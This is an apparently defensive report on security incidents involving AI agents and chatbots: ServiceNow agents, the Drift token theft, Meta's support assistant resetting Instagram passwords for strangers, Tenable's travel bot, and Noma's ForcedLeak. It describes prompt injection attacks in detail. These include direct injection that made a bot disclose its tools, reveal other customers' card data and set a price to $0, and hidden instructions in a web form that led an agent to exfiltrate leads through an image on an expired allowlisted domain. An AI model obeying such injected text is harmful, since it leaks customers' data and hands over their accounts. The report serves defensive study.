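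ServiceNow still offers email matching for Slack and Teams, and many companies will want to keep it because employees dislike extra logins. They could allow it for reading help articles and filing tickets, and require a login before the chatbot resets a password or changes a record. They should also check where the email address comes from. ServiceNow's sample script takes it from another system's response, which is much safer than accepting whatever address the caller supplies.

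ServiceNow's management tool, AI Control Tower, can require a designated reviewer to approve each new agent before anyone publishes it. The reviewer should test which records the agent can change, because descriptions are unreliable. Costello's first report described Record Management as limited to tickets and other tasks, but in his second report it created user accounts. The trade report *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) describes how ServiceNow's own testers got an agent built for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. A reviewer could have asked why that agent had permission to edit salaries.

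The reviewer also has to distinguish between who may start an agent and what the agent may do. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) warns that customers often confuse the two. Restricting Record Management to administrators would not have stopped Costello, because the platform treated him as one. Role filtering is more useful here because it limits an agent to a list of approved roles, even when the person using it has more. If that list had left out the administrator role, the agent should have been unable to create another administrator, whoever was using it.

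Newly activated installations now refuse access to any agent that has no access rule of its own. Customers who upgrade from an older release have to switch this on themselves.

**Removal of unused agents.** Record Management was dangerous even at companies that had never used it, because it came with the application and an agent only had to be active to run. AI Control Tower flags agents that nobody has used for more than ninety days, so that administrators can deactivate or delete them. Administrators should review the example agents in a new installation sooner than that. *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that ServiceNow patched three more flaws of maximum severity in August 2026. If another outsider gets in, deactivating unused agents will limit the intruder to those that are still active.

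## The Drift sales chatbot: stolen access tokens

In August 2025 attackers copied customer records from the Salesforce accounts of companies that used Drift, a sales chatbot from the software firm Salesloft. Each Drift customer had its own credentials, unlike ServiceNow's customers, who had all depended on one shared secret. But Salesloft kept those credentials together, so the attackers could collect them for hundreds of companies by breaking into Salesloft.

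### Why Drift held its customers' tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites to answer visitors and turn promising conversations into sales leads (Krebs on Security, 2025). Sales staff usually keep their leads in a customer database such as Salesforce, so Drift needs permission to add records there. Companies could also connect Drift to Slack, Amazon and Microsoft cloud storage, and Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for businesses.

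Suppose Priya administers Salesforce at a software company. To connect Drift to Salesforce, she clicks a button in Drift, logs in to Salesforce with her password and a code from her phone, and approves the request. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a refresh token. That night, while Priya is asleep, a visitor to the company's website asks the chatbot for a demonstration and leaves an email address. Drift sends the address to Salesforce with the access token, and Salesforce creates a new lead. If the access token has expired, Drift first uses the refresh token to get a new access token. Salesforce doesn't ask Priya for her password or code again.

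Sales and support tools need this standing access because they work when nobody is there to log in. Pylon, a support product that also connects to Salesforce, requests separate permissions to reach the customer's records, get long-lived tokens and work in the background. The supplier has to store the tokens where its software can read them at any hour. Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it until it expires. Multi-factor login doesn't prevent this, because it applied only when Priya approved the connection.

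A refresh token is a little harder to misuse because, under the OAuth standard, an application such as Drift must also present its own secret when it exchanges one. Salesloft has not said whether the attackers had Drift's secret. According to Clari/Salesloft's public security page, *Trust Center*, the company later replaced these application keys, which made all the affected tokens useless.

### How the attackers reached the tokens

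Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate, and published Mandiant's findings on the same page. Mandiant dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. From March to June the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where programmers store source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also searched for secrets using personal access tokens, which let a program into GitHub without the usual login. They then got into Drift's AWS account and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

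Salesloft has not fully explained either step. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that the company had not said how the intruders entered GitHub or AWS, or why it kept the tokens in AWS. Mandiant's closing summary does not answer those questions either, but it lists the replacement of secrets found in the code among the repairs. A cloud credential left in the code would explain how the intruders moved from GitHub to AWS, though neither company says there was one. According to TechRadar, ShinyHunters, an extortion group that claims the theft, says it found the OAuth tokens in the source code itself. Mandiant's account deserves more weight because Mandiant examined the systems.

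Salesloft has since got rid of personal access tokens for its source code because they bypassed single sign-on. It also says it now changes its application secrets frequently and keeps them in secure storage.

### From the first export to the revocation

The Google Threat Intelligence Group published the original report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), on 26 August 2025. Larsen and colleagues date the exports from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers took records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched their copies for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Larsen and colleagues believe these credentials were the main target, because they could give access to other systems.

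Cloudflare (2025), which provides network services to websites, reconstructed the theft of its own data almost to the second. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August with Drift's credential. Over the next two days they listed the types of record, counted the accounts, contacts and users, and studied how the support team handled cases. They also checked how many requests Salesforce would accept, which Cloudflare thinks was to avoid detection. On 17 August they returned from a different network address and exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare could still trace the theft through other logs.

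Cloudflare does not ask customers to put credentials in support cases, but some had pasted them in while describing a technical problem. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. The theft from Salesloft therefore affected Cloudflare's customers, including some who had probably never heard of Drift.

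The attackers also read email in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, which they opened on 9 August using tokens for a feature called Drift Email. The tokens worked only for mailboxes that their owners had connected to Drift, so the attackers could not access the companies' other mailboxes.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every access and refresh token for Drift's connection to Salesforce, which ended the exports. In its first notice, Salesloft announced "a security issue" and asked administrators to reconnect but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesloft also wrongly assured customers without a Salesforce connection that they were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed the mailbox thefts and told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as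 compromised. Elastic, a maker of search software, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that the attackers may have had access to one of its mailboxes.

Google revoked the email tokens, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel each key with that service, because Salesloft could not do it for them. Salesloft took the whole chatbot offline on 5 September, the last day of the intrusion in Mandiant's timeline, and restored it on 16 September.

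### What "more than 700" counts

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes Austin Larsen of Google, who said the company knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". That number covers companies that the attackers could have stolen data from, or tried to steal from, and Google has not confirmed a theft at each one. For example, CyberScoop later counted the login-software company Okta among the 700 targets, although the attackers failed to access Okta's records. Larsen gave the figure before Google had confirmed the mailbox thefts, so it presumably covers only companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce.

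Other counts from the time are hard to reconcile with that figure. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", while nearly 40 companies had disclosed by September that they were affected. Okta wrote in November that the attackers had compromised more than 700 organizations, a stronger claim than Google's. Nobody has published a confirmed total, but probably well over 40 companies lost data, because a company that loses only business contact details may not have to disclose it.

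### Who did it

Google calls the attackers UNC6395, and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1. "UNC" stands for "uncategorized", meaning that Google has not matched them to a group it already knows.

Many reports name ShinyHunters in connection with the Drift thefts, partly because a separate campaign targeted Salesforce customers in the same months. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) treats the two campaigns separately. In the other campaign, a group labelled UNC6040 telephoned employees, posed as IT support and persuaded them to approve a malicious application. Some of those victims later received ransom demands in the name of ShinyHunters. The FBI mentions no such demands in its account of the Drift thefts.

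In late August a Telegram channel that used the ShinyHunters name, among others, began claiming responsibility for the Salesloft theft without offering proof. By 1 September, Larsen had told Krebs on Security that no compelling evidence linked the theft to ShinyHunters or any other known group, and that the channel's most active members seemed to know only what the press had reported. On 17 September, *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025) reported a more specific claim of 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. Larsen's remark predates this claim, so it cannot settle whether the claim is true, but anyone who had read Google's figure could have come up with a number like 760.

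Later events have not settled the matter either. In October, Krebs on Security (2025) linked a ShinyHunters extortion website to the telephone group, UNC6040. Dutch police arrested a suspected ShinyHunters member in September 2026 (Corder, 2026), but the arrest does not connect the group to the Drift thefts unless investigators produce evidence about those thefts.

### One supplier, hundreds of customers

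As with the ServiceNow flaw, the attack did not require prompt injection. The attackers had Drift's tokens, so they could send requests directly to Salesforce without typing to the chatbot or planting text for it to read. Drift was not a confused deputy, because nobody tricked it into using its authority. Tokens stolen from a newsletter service or a shared calendar with the same access would have exposed the same records.

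A customer could do little to protect the tokens, which were in Salesloft's AWS account. In CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Sam Curry, the security chief of the network-security firm Zscaler (and not the researcher who tested McHire), said that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds or thousands of others. A questionnaire can establish that a supplier has a policy on storing secrets, but it is much less likely to reveal that one stolen credential gives access to all of them, which is how Tyler McLellan of Google described the breach to CyberScoop.

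Customers controlled how much access they gave Drift and how long they left it in place. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July 2025 for unrelated reasons, but planned to keep the token active until the end of August while it checked that nothing still used it. The attackers used the token in the meantime, and Zscaler revoked it when Salesforce sent a warning, a week after the thefts had ended. The security company Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its connections in April, according to Sophos (2025). Sophos still used the chatbot but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which it says greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

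Revoking a token takes little work. In Salesforce, a token stops working as soon as someone revokes the application's access, and an administrator can also block the application for the whole company, as Apideck's *Salesforce* explains. Zscaler could therefore have revoked the token in July and reconnected Drift if something broke.

### Which defenses would have worked

**Limits by network address** are the only defense that the campaign directly tested. Drift's requests come from a fixed set of addresses, which Salesloft publishes, and Salesforce customers can refuse requests from anywhere else. Okta had set this up beforehand. Its *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because the request came from an unauthorized address. Zscaler had no such limit, and it lost customers' contact details and the text of some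 support cases. Okta sells login security and has an interest in this story, but Curry drew the same lesson from Zscaler's loss, and the FBI also recommends address limits.

Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that IP address restrictions can take days or weeks of testing to set up, and many suppliers' products do not offer them at all. A more patient attacker might also get past them. The intruders had been inside Drift's AWS account, and if they could have sent their requests through Drift's own servers, those requests would have reached Salesforce from an approved address. Bradbury said that the intruders made only a short burst of attempts on Okta.

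A token can also be bound to the application that requested it. One method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The application creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys, keeps one private and signs each request with it. The server ties the token to that pair and refuses the token if the signature is missing or wrong. Bradbury argues that DPoP would have avoided the central problem in this attack. A copied token alone would have been useless on the attackers' own computers, but they had stolen other secrets from Salesloft and might have stolen the private key too. Binding is therefore much stronger if the private key stays in hardware that can sign requests but never releases the key. Customers can't add binding themselves, because both the chatbot supplier and the service that receives the token have to support it.

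In a similar theft that began in late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Okta also used Gainsight and again lost nothing, and credits the company's standing requirements for suppliers, which include limits by address and by client.

**Narrower permissions** would have reduced the loss but not prevented the break-in. The scope that Pylon requests covers Salesforce records in general, so in practice the token is limited by the permissions of the account that approves the connection. If Priya approves it with her administrator's account, the token can reach nearly everything. Pylon's *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?* advises customers to create a separate account for the connection. That account can read and edit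 companies and contacts but only read the list of users, and Pylon does not need permission to modify all data.

The attackers took only support cases from Cloudflare. If Drift's account had been unable to read cases, they would not have got the correspondence or the 104 tokens. But they had also counted Cloudflare's accounts and contacts, and might well have taken those instead. A chatbot that only files new leads should not need to read old ones either, but one that recognizes returning customers has to look up some existing records, and a thief with its token could read them too.

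Short token lifetimes and regular replacement (rotation) would mostly have slowed the attackers down. An access token that lasts an hour is long enough for a three-minute export, and anyone with a usable refresh token can get another. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. The attackers waited about four and a half days between their first login and the export, so weekly replacement would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of locking them out before the export. But attackers who expect rotation can export the data on the first day, or steal the new token if they still have access to the supplier's store.

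The OAuth standard describes a more useful form of rotation, in which the server issues a new refresh token at every exchange and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real application both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails and reveals the theft, though the thief may have finished exporting data by then.

An alert on bulk export would have come too late to save Cloudflare's support cases unless it also triggered an automatic block, because few security teams can investigate an alert and revoke a token within three minutes. An alert on the 12 August login, which came from an address that Drift did not use, would have given Cloudflare more than four days. An export alert would still have had some value, because Cloudflare did not learn of the theft until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, six days after the export. Until then, neither Cloudflare nor its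 customers knew to replace the exposed tokens.

**Keeping secrets out of support tickets** would not have prevented the theft of contact details, but it would have denied the attackers what they most wanted. A written rule is not enough, since Cloudflare's customers pasted in tokens that nobody had requested. After the theft, Cloudflare built a scanner that looked for the typical patterns of its own tokens and for unusually random strings of characters. A company can run the same kind of scan on each ticket or chat message as it arrives, remove any secret before storing the text, and tell the customer to replace it. The scan will miss some secrets, particularly passwords that are ordinary words in a sentence. Deleting old tickets, or archiving them where the chatbot's account cannot read them, limits the damage from the secrets it misses.

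## Meta's support assistant and a test travel bot: too much power over accounts and prices

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for a password reset and giving their own email addresses. They didn't need stolen tokens like those taken from Drift, because the assistant could already reset passwords and the software behind it did not check who owned the account. A few months earlier, the security firm Tenable had built a travel-booking bot with a similar weakness. Its researchers got the bot to reveal other customers' card details and to cut the price of a trip to $0.

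### What the assistant could do

Meta had good reasons to automate its support. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General Moody Leads AGs Calling on Meta to Protect Users' Accounts*, 40 attorneys general had pressed the company over account takeovers that locked users out. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta conceded that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and said it was testing an AI assistant on Facebook. It also reported that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the US and Canada. Meta didn't give the starting rate, so this relative increase could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%.

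Meta released its support assistant on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026, wherever its AI products were available (Meta, 2026). The assistant typically replied in under five seconds. Besides answering questions, it could reset passwords, change profile and privacy settings, and report scams. Meta's product page also listed changing contact information, setting up two-factor login and helping people regain access to an account. Most of these actions were to start on Facebook and reach Instagram later, but Meta had already begun offering the assistant to people locked out of either service, starting with some cases in the US and Canada.

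Locked-out customers are the hardest to help safely because they can't sign in to prove which account is theirs. They have to prove ownership some other way, and often they have lost the phone or mailbox that would prove it. Meta promised that people would keep a key role in its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, but it did not mention account recovery.

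### A code sent to the wrong person

Suppose Noor has an Instagram account registered to her email address. A stranger gives the assistant Noor's username in a chat and asks it to add a new email address to the account. The assistant sends a code to the new address. The stranger types the code into the chat, and the assistant displays a button for resetting the password. The stranger chooses a new password and logs in.

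Hackers showed this sequence in a video, which The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* describes step by step. The attacker first used a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, to seem close to the victim's home. TechCrunch checked that the mailbox in the video had received a code. No Meta employee or contractor took part in any of the chats, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026).

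The code proved that the stranger could read email at the new address. This check catches typing errors when a signed-in customer changes her address. But it was no evidence that the stranger owned Noor's account, because the stranger had chosen the address. If the assistant had sent the code to Noor's work address, the stranger could not have continued, and Noor would have had a warning.

Location was weak evidence too. In December, Meta had written that its systems were better than ever at recognizing a user's familiar devices and places. A device is fairly hard to imitate remotely, but anyone can rent a VPN connection in the city listed on a victim's profile.

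Attackers reportedly seized the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora and John Bentivegna, chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, among others. Many reports also list the Obama White House account, which had not posted since 2017. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked that account but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Much of the motive was money, since very short usernames can sell for six-figure sums, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. Thieves used to need phishing, control of the victim's phone number or a bribed telecom employee to steal a username.

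### Meta's explanation

Meta described the cause in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June. A locked-out user could ask the assistant's recovery tool, High Touch Support, to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the user gave didn't match the one on the account, but because of a bug in "a separate code path", it sent the link anyway.

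This differs slightly from the hackers' video, in which the assistant attaches the new address to the account before the reset. In both versions, no check confirmed that the new address belonged to the account's owner.

Meta also wrote that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". That is hard to accept as a description of the recovery service, which gave accounts to strangers, but it may well be true of the language model. The Decoder calls the attack a prompt injection, whereas Willison (2026) thinks it hardly qualifies as one and blames Meta for giving a support bot the power to complete a takeover in one step. Willison's argument is stronger, because the attackers made the same request that an honest customer with a new email address would make, without disguising it. If Meta has described the bug correctly, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have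 sent the same links.

The Decoder's other label, confused deputy, fits well, because the assistant used Meta's authority for people who had none over the accounts they named.

### 20,225 people, and the dates

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) confirms the reported figure. Meta's entry lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. The entry gives no end date, so this gap is how long Meta took to notice the attacks, not necessarily how long they lasted.

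*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, an article in the newsletter this week in security, reports that Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people that attackers had compromised their accounts. In its letter, however, Meta calls this figure an upper bound. Meta counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor login and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Some of them may have been genuine owners using the tool as intended. But the count leaves out anyone who had two-factor login and lost only their password. Attackers could therefore have reset the passwords of more than 20,225 people, even if fewer than that lost control of their accounts.

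The attacks may also have begun earlier. 404 Media found that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, a finding repeated in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). This does not prove that anyone had used the method by then, and Meta presumably took its April date from its own records. Either way, Meta missed the attacks for weeks. A daily count of resets sent to addresses that were not on the account would have revealed the bug, because that count should have been zero.

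An intruder could have read private messages, dates of birth and contact details. Meta wrote that it did not know what, if anything, the attackers had looked at.

### Did two-factor login stop the takeovers?

Reports disagree about whether two-factor login protected Instagram users. The Decoder wrote that the attackers bypassed it entirely, and Quartz (2026) and Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* also reported a bypass. Some victims said the same, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot*. But Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers who released the video said their method failed against any account with two-factor login.

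Meta's letter largely resolves the conflict. The attacker could reset the password even if the owner had turned on two-factor login, but could not then log in. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had targeted protected accounts with password resets but had not taken them over. An owner with two-factor login could therefore find that her password no longer worked and reasonably conclude that someone had got past her protection.

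The letter is Meta's own account, and the count of 20,225 is not independent evidence for it because Meta excluded accounts with two-factor login from the start. The hackers' statement is better support, since they had reason to exaggerate what their method could do. Some of the victims who reported a bypass may have lost their accounts in another way. The Decoder repeats a claim by the security blog The CyberSec Guru that a second method, using Facebook's recovery process, was circulating at the same time. Meta's letter does not mention this second method.

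### The fix

Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, removed the faulty code from the live service and cancelled every reset link the code had produced. It required the owners of all potentially affected accounts to verify their identity again before logging in, and told them to choose new passwords. As of 5 June it had not added the missing check, but it promised to do so before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery processes on its other services.

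On 1 June, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone announced that the company had fixed the issue. The next day, more users reported hijacked accounts, and members of a Telegram channel claimed that the method still worked. TechCrunch, which reported both, cautions that nobody can be sure all these accounts were hijacked in the same way. Some owners may only have discovered on Tuesday that they had lost their accounts over the weekend. According to developers cited by Android Authority, Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat and had left the software behind it reachable. No source confirms this claim, which contradicts Meta's letter. It would be an easy mistake to make, however, because hiding the button makes the chat appear closed to ordinary customers, while an attacker can still send requests directly to the server.

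### Tenable's travel bot

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel bot that Tenable built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which requires no programming. The researchers filled a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, with invented customers and card numbers. They gave the bot tools to create a reservation, look one up by its number and update it. They also gave it a price list for extras such as a spa day, and written instructions restricting its behavior.

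At first the bot followed its instructions and refused to reveal which tools it had. The researchers then used a direct prompt injection, rewording the question to look like instructions from the bot's operator, and the bot listed all its tools.

Getting the card details was even easier. The researchers had chosen a tool that fetched a single reservation, expecting that each customer would see only one. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the bot ran the tool three times and returned the card details from all three. The tool returned only one record per call, but it did not check whose record it was. McHire had the same flaw in its record numbers, but an attacker there had to send requests to the server, while a customer here could just ask the bot.

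In the last test, the researchers made a trip free by telling the bot to change its price from $1,000 to $0. The bot needed the update tool so that customers could change their dates or add a guest, but the same permission covered every field in the reservation, including the price.

Tenable built the bot itself, so the test shows only that a bot with this combination of tools, permissions and instructions can be built in Copilot Studio, and that written instructions did not protect this one. It does not show how many companies have built anything like it. Tenable also gives no success rate, so its report does not establish how often the same requests would work, or whether better instructions would have protected the bot for longer. No one travelled on the $0 booking, and a real travel company might have a payment system that rejects such a booking, or a clerk who notices it.

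The researchers also chose to store card numbers beside travel dates and let the bot read both, which arguably built in the failure they later found. Tenable had some interest in a dramatic result because it sells software for monitoring AI tools. Still, its choices all seem plausible for an employee who is not a programmer and needs a booking bot quickly. Even Meta, which employs many programmers, released a support tool that did not check whose account it was changing.

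### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest fix, though it can fail, is to add a sentence to the model's instructions, such as "never reset a password unless the customer owns the account" or "never change a price". This takes a minute and does not slow down customers. Tenable's bot had similar instructions but still did what they prohibited.

Even a perfectly obedient model would have had trouble in Meta's case. To follow an instruction to help only the account's owner, a model has to be able to tell whether it is talking to the owner, and the chat did not contain that information. Noor and the stranger would type nearly the same words. A model told to be suspicious could ask more questions, but the stranger could find many of the answers on Noor's profile. A model suspicious enough to stop the stranger would probably turn Noor away too.

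Instructions can still make a bot explain its limits politely or collect the details that a later check will need, but the company should not treat them as the check itself.

### Moving the check into server-side code

Before the Instagram tool sends a reset link, the server looks up the address on the account and allows the link to go only there. This check doesn't depend on the conversation, so the stranger's wording can't change the result. It takes a fraction of a second, so Noor still gets her link almost at once.

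The travel bot's lookup tool should also take the customer's identity from the login and return only that customer's reservations. The update tool should accept new dates and a number of guests but not a price, which ordinary software can calculate from the price list. Tenable similarly recommends limiting a bot's write access to particular fields, even if the company has to split its data into separate stores to do so. Card numbers should be in a store that the bot cannot read, because it doesn't need them to change a trip's dates. The main drawback is the development time. Copilot Studio attracts people who don't write code, and they may need a programmer for this work.

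A server-side check can also fail. Meta said the fault was in ordinary code, so the company already had its check in the right place, or meant to. But a company can test code conclusively. One tester who requested a reset to an address that was not on the account would have found Meta's bug. Once the code refuses such an address, it will refuse it however the next customer words the request, whereas a model that has refused a thousand such requests may still grant the next one. A company has to test every route to a password reset, though, because Meta's bug was in a path separate from the tool.

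A more serious problem with a strict comparison is that it also rejects honest users who have lost access to their old mailbox, who are among the people a recovery service exists to help. They need another way to prove who they are. The Decoder suggests sending a notification to a device that the owner has already verified. Meta also accepts an optional selfie video, but according to The CyberSec Guru, attackers got past automated identity checks by using AI video generators to turn victims' public photos into realistic clips. Meta does not confirm this in its letter. If it is true, a selfie video is poor evidence for anyone with many public photos of their face.

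A company could instead send a warning to the old address and every known device, wait perhaps three days before making the change, and cancel the request if the owner objects. The wait would be a nuisance for most honest customers, but a serious loss for someone who sells through Instagram. It also does little to protect an abandoned account if nobody reads its email.

### Requiring a person's approval

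The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before adding an address. Many would have, but attackers also trick human support staff into giving them access, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, points out in Krebs on Security. People were trading stolen usernames long before Meta's assistant existed, and they relied partly on bribed insiders.

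Approval works much better for the travel bot than for account recovery, because the reviewer can see the problem in the request itself. A clerk asked to change the price of reservation 24 from $1,000 to $0 can tell at once that something is wrong, whereas a request to send a reset link to a customer's new email address looks normal. Unless the clerk also has independent evidence that the customer owns the account, approval only adds a delay. The approver must also be someone other than the person asking. ServiceNow's agents sent their approval requests to an impostor, who approved them.

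Meta's manual review of a disputed account takes days, according to The CyberSec Guru, and by then a thief may have resold the username. Although the automation saved time for ordinary customers, victims of the Instagram takeovers it enabled told 404 Media (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*) that they had no way to reach a person. One user quoted by CPO Magazine spent six hours trying and received four broken links from the AI assistant.

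Account recovery stays fast for most customers if staff review only the cases that code cannot decide. Suppose 1,000 customers a day are locked out of a service, and 900 of them can still read their old email. The server can send those 900 a link within seconds. If staff need fifteen minutes for each of the other 100 cases, the reviews take 25 hours a day, which is work for about three full-time employees. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 250 hours and would make 900 people wait, even though the server could have decided their cases by comparing two email addresses.

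The same division suits the travel bot. The bot can change dates by itself, software can set the price, and a member of staff can decide whether a customer whose flight was cancelled deserves a discount. The Next Web reports that customers of Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, have been reluctant to let agents take actions that cost real money, and quotes the analyst Rebecca Wettemann on their fear of an AI "refunding a bunch of transactions" overnight. A cap on what the bot can give away without approval would limit that loss, provided the server adds up each customer's discounts so that nobody can get around the cap by asking for many small ones.

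## Agentforce and Copilot Studio: instructions hidden in public forms

In September 2025 the security firm Noma reported that a stranger could steal customer records from Salesforce by filling in a company's sales-enquiry form. The theft would happen later, when an employee asked the company's own agent about the enquiry. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to chat with the agent, as the people who took over Instagram accounts did with Meta's assistant. Unlike the attacks that used a guessed password at McHire or stolen Drift tokens, it works only because a language model reads the text.

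### A sales enquiry that contained instructions

Web-to-Lead is a Salesforce feature that puts a form on a company's website and saves each submission as a lead, the record of a possible customer. An agent built with Agentforce can read the lead and help a salesperson respond to it.

Suppose Ben sells software to dental clinics. A stranger fills in his company's form under an invented name and writes a list of questions in the description box. Ben later asks the agent to check the new lead, answer its questions and draft a reply. In one question, the stranger asks for the email addresses of the company's other leads, so the agent looks them up. The last item is an instruction to end the message with a picture whose web address includes those email addresses. When Ben's browser displays the message, it requests the picture from the stranger's server, which records the request, including the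 email addresses. Ben sees a draft reply, perhaps with a broken picture at the bottom.

Noma called this attack ForcedLeak and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. Noma's report *ForcedLeak*, which Nytro (2025) reposted, says the researchers prepared the attack by first asking the agent what color red and yellow make. It answered "Orange", which Noma took as a sign that the agent's topic limits were too loose. Stricter limits might not have helped much, though, because a sales agent should answer questions about sales leads.

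The researchers then compared the fields on the form. The boxes for names, company and email address hold only 40 or 80 characters, too few for the hidden instructions, but the description box holds 42,000. The text Noma finally used was about 400 characters long, so a limit short enough to block it would also block many honest enquiries.

Noma also wrote the employee's request, and its wording probably helped the attack. The request told the agent to respond to the lead's questions, which gave the agent some reason to act on whatever the lead had asked. A request for only a summary would have given it less reason. Noma doesn't report how often the attack would succeed with either request. Still, the request was realistic, because salespeople routinely answer questions from leads.

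### The five-dollar domain

Salesforce already had a protection against pictures from unknown servers. Its site sends the browser a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load images and other material. Ben's browser could load the picture only because the stranger's server was on that list.

Noma found that the registration for one domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses had expired. Anyone can register a domain once its owner lets it lapse, and Noma bought this one for $5. The browser checked only the name, which was still on the list, so it sent the data to Noma.

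According to Noma, the theft would have been impossible without a way past the policy. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, likewise calls it a classic case of the lethal trifecta, with an image used to get the data out. The policy may have had another gap besides the expired domain. The version Noma printed also allowed images from every address under one of Amazon's main cloud domains, where any customer can rent storage or a server. An attacker might have been able to receive the data there without buying a domain, though Noma doesn't report testing those addresses.

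Salesforce regained control of the expired domain, as SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports. Any company with an allowlist can make the same mistake, because projects end and people forget why an address was added. Each entry needs a named owner and a stated purpose. The company should renew its own domains automatically and delete a domain's entry before giving the domain up. Salesforce lets administrators disable an address without deleting it, so they can find unneeded entries by switching them off one at a time.

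### Salesforce's Trusted URLs rule

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce began enforcing a new rule for its agents on 8 September, according to Martin's *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (2025). Noma published its findings on 25 September.

Under the rule, an administrator has to approve every outside web address that an agent may produce or contact. According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, Salesforce's software replaces every unapproved address in a reply with a placeholder before the agent's chat window displays the reply. The browser then can't request a picture from that address, and the employee can't click a link to it. Removing links also protects the employee from fake login pages. The software checks addresses inside page-formatting code too, because that code can load a background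 image without showing any link.

This check runs outside the model, so the wording of an enquiry can't change it. Salesforce calls it a "defense-in-depth control" that applies after a successful prompt injection (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The agent may still obey the stranger's instructions, but the check closes one route for sending out stolen data.

How well the rule protects a company depends on which addresses the company has approved. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* points out that approved addresses apply to a customer's whole Salesforce installation, not just to its agents. A marketing team that approves a site to display its images on a web page may therefore also let the sales agent send data there. Administrators can also use a wildcard to approve many related addresses at once, but PromptArmor advises against this for any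 site where the public can post material.

Two attacks on other products show the danger of approving a site that accepts data from anyone. Willison (2026) describes how PromptArmor had an AI agent upload files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, where the attacker could collect them later. The service was on the agent's list of permitted addresses. In the other attack, the email assistant Superhuman copied the contents of dozens of sensitive emails into an attacker's Google Form.

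Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses Google's document site as its example of an address to approve. Following that example could lead an administrator into a similar problem, because Google also hosts public forms there, and anyone can create one. Whether an agent could send data to such a form depends on its other settings, so an administrator should test this before approving the site. If employees only need to open documents, the administrator can at least leave image loading from that site switched off.

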